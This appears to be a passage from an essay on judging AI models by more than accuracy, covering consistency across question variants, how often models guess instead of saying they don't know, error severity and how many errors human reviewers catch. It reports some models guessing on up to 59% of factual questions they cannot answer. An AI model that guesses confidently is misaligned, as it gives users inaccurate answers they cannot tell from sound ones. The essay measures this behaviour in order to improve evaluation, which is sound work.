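*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but when they had to be right across repeated tries and all four variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

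Consistency matters because it lets a user learn from past results which tasks an AI will fail. Suppose two AIs are each right 97% of the time on a firm's 100 recurring tasks. The first always fails on the same three, which the firm can identify with one careful round of checks. If doing those three by hand takes ten minutes each, this adds an average of 0.3 minutes per task across all 100. The second fails on a random 3% of attempts at every task, so its user has to keep checking every result, which takes 11.6 minutes per task in Lijo's model.

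Random errors do have one advantage, which is that running the task twice and comparing the answers will expose most of them. This check won't catch a mistake that the AI makes every time.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got its original version wrong, so the scores don't show how often the tested models fail on ordinary easy questions. Of the wrong answers, 73% were on questions of visual perception, which suggests where to look for errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that models with similar total scores on visual tasks can have different weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra was stronger overall than Qwen-3.8-Max but worse at perceiving colour. A buyer who switches between two such models may therefore have to relearn what to check.

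Accuracy scores also count "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, although a checker has to catch only the wrong answer. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on factual questions that it can't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60 and 59 on the firm's Intelligence Index. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon guessed on 11% of such questions and Opus 5.5 on 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest factual accuracy of any model the firm tested, but guessed on 59%.

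Two hypothetical AIs each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 400, the first guesses half the time and the second guesses 11% of the time.

| | Guesses on 50% | Guesses on 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 44 |
| "I don't know" | 200 | 356 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 25% | 6.8% |
| Cost per question, in minutes | 21.5 | 13.9 |

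The last row uses Lijo's model for the answers and an assumed ten minutes for a person to find an answer when the AI gives none. The AI that guesses less is cheaper unless finding an answer takes about an hour or more. A guess may therefore be worth having on very hard questions, especially if it is easy to test.

These differences hardly affect the overall ranking. The Intelligence Index gives a 5% weight to not guessing, so a model that cut its guessing from 59% to 4% would gain less than three points. A model that is consistent on easy questions may also still guess on hard ones. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

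### What to report with a score

With little extra effort, a developer could report consistency and guessing alongside accuracy by repeating and rewording some questions and counting the refusals. Artificial Analysis already does something similar in its Decision Index, which tests whether a model's decision stays the same when the order of the options or the wording changes.

Developers should also report how serious the errors are. Suppose one AI is 98% accurate and each of its errors loses an hour of work, while another is 99% accurate and each of its errors loses a hundred hours. The first AI's output isn't worth checking, and the time lost averages 1.2 minutes per task. The second AI's output needs more than 12 minutes of checking per task, and the average time lost, including the checking, is 17.5 minutes. One of Ahuja's tasks was to screen names against a reference list. A missed match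 is a regulatory incident and a false match only makes extra work, but an accuracy score counts each as one error. A benchmark could at least report the two separately.

A developer can show how predictable a system's errors are by reporting the share of cases that people must review to reach each of several levels of reliability, as Chatrath and colleagues do. Buyers can then choose the level they need. A measure of how well confidence tracks accuracy is less useful by itself, because a system can assign low confidence to exactly the answers that are bad and still produce too many of them.

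The share of errors that real users catch is the most informative figure and the hardest to get. Chatrath and colleagues assume a value for it, and *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. A direct test would give typical users a mixture of correct and incorrect outputs from each model and record how many errors they caught, how long they took and how many correct outputs they made wrong. If users catch 60% of the errors of a 98% accurate model but only 10% of the subtler errors of a 99% accurate one, the first leaves 8 uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs and the second leaves 9.

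Such a test would be expensive to repeat for every model and every kind of work, and Gan and Gan's calculations suggest that it would need hundreds of known errors to detect a moderate change. Developers could begin with a few common jobs. They could also measure how often an AI's failures leave visible traces. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model read the full logs of 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Showing this evidence to users might help them find errors much faster, which would increase the AI's value without changing its benchmark score.

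### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy is arguably still the best single predictor of an AI's value. A more accurate AI always helps a calibrated checker if its errors are no more harmful and no harder to find, and a large enough improvement reduces the number of uncaught errors however careless people become. When nobody checks, accuracy alone determines how many errors go uncaught.

The two studies that challenge accuracy most directly also support this reply. In Ahuja's study, 25 setups could produce a correct result once but failed his full standard, and 22 of them fell short on accuracy, though usually on something else as well. Among the 14 agents in Chatrath and colleagues' results that qualified without sending every case to a person, the correlation between an agent's accuracy and the share of cases people had to review was about −0.8. The correlation between that share and how well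 the agent's confidence ranked its errors was only about 0.1, with better ranking going with slightly more review. The agents' accuracy ranged from 66% to 76%, and an agent that starts ten points short of the target needs people to review many of its cases, however well its confidence ranks its errors.

Accuracy is therefore a good guide for choosing between systems whose scores are far apart, or for work that nobody will check anyway. It doesn't help much with choosing between nearly tied systems or deciding when to stop checking, because those decisions depend on how many errors remain and how much harm each would do.

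Accuracy also has to be measured on the tasks the AI will do. One of the four models Ahuja tested was right 92.7% of the time across all tasks, about three points below the average of the other three. But it was right only 31.9% of the time when reconciling accounts, while the next-worst model was right 91.7% of the time. A firm that wanted an AI to reconcile its accounts could have relied on an accuracy score if it used the score for that task.
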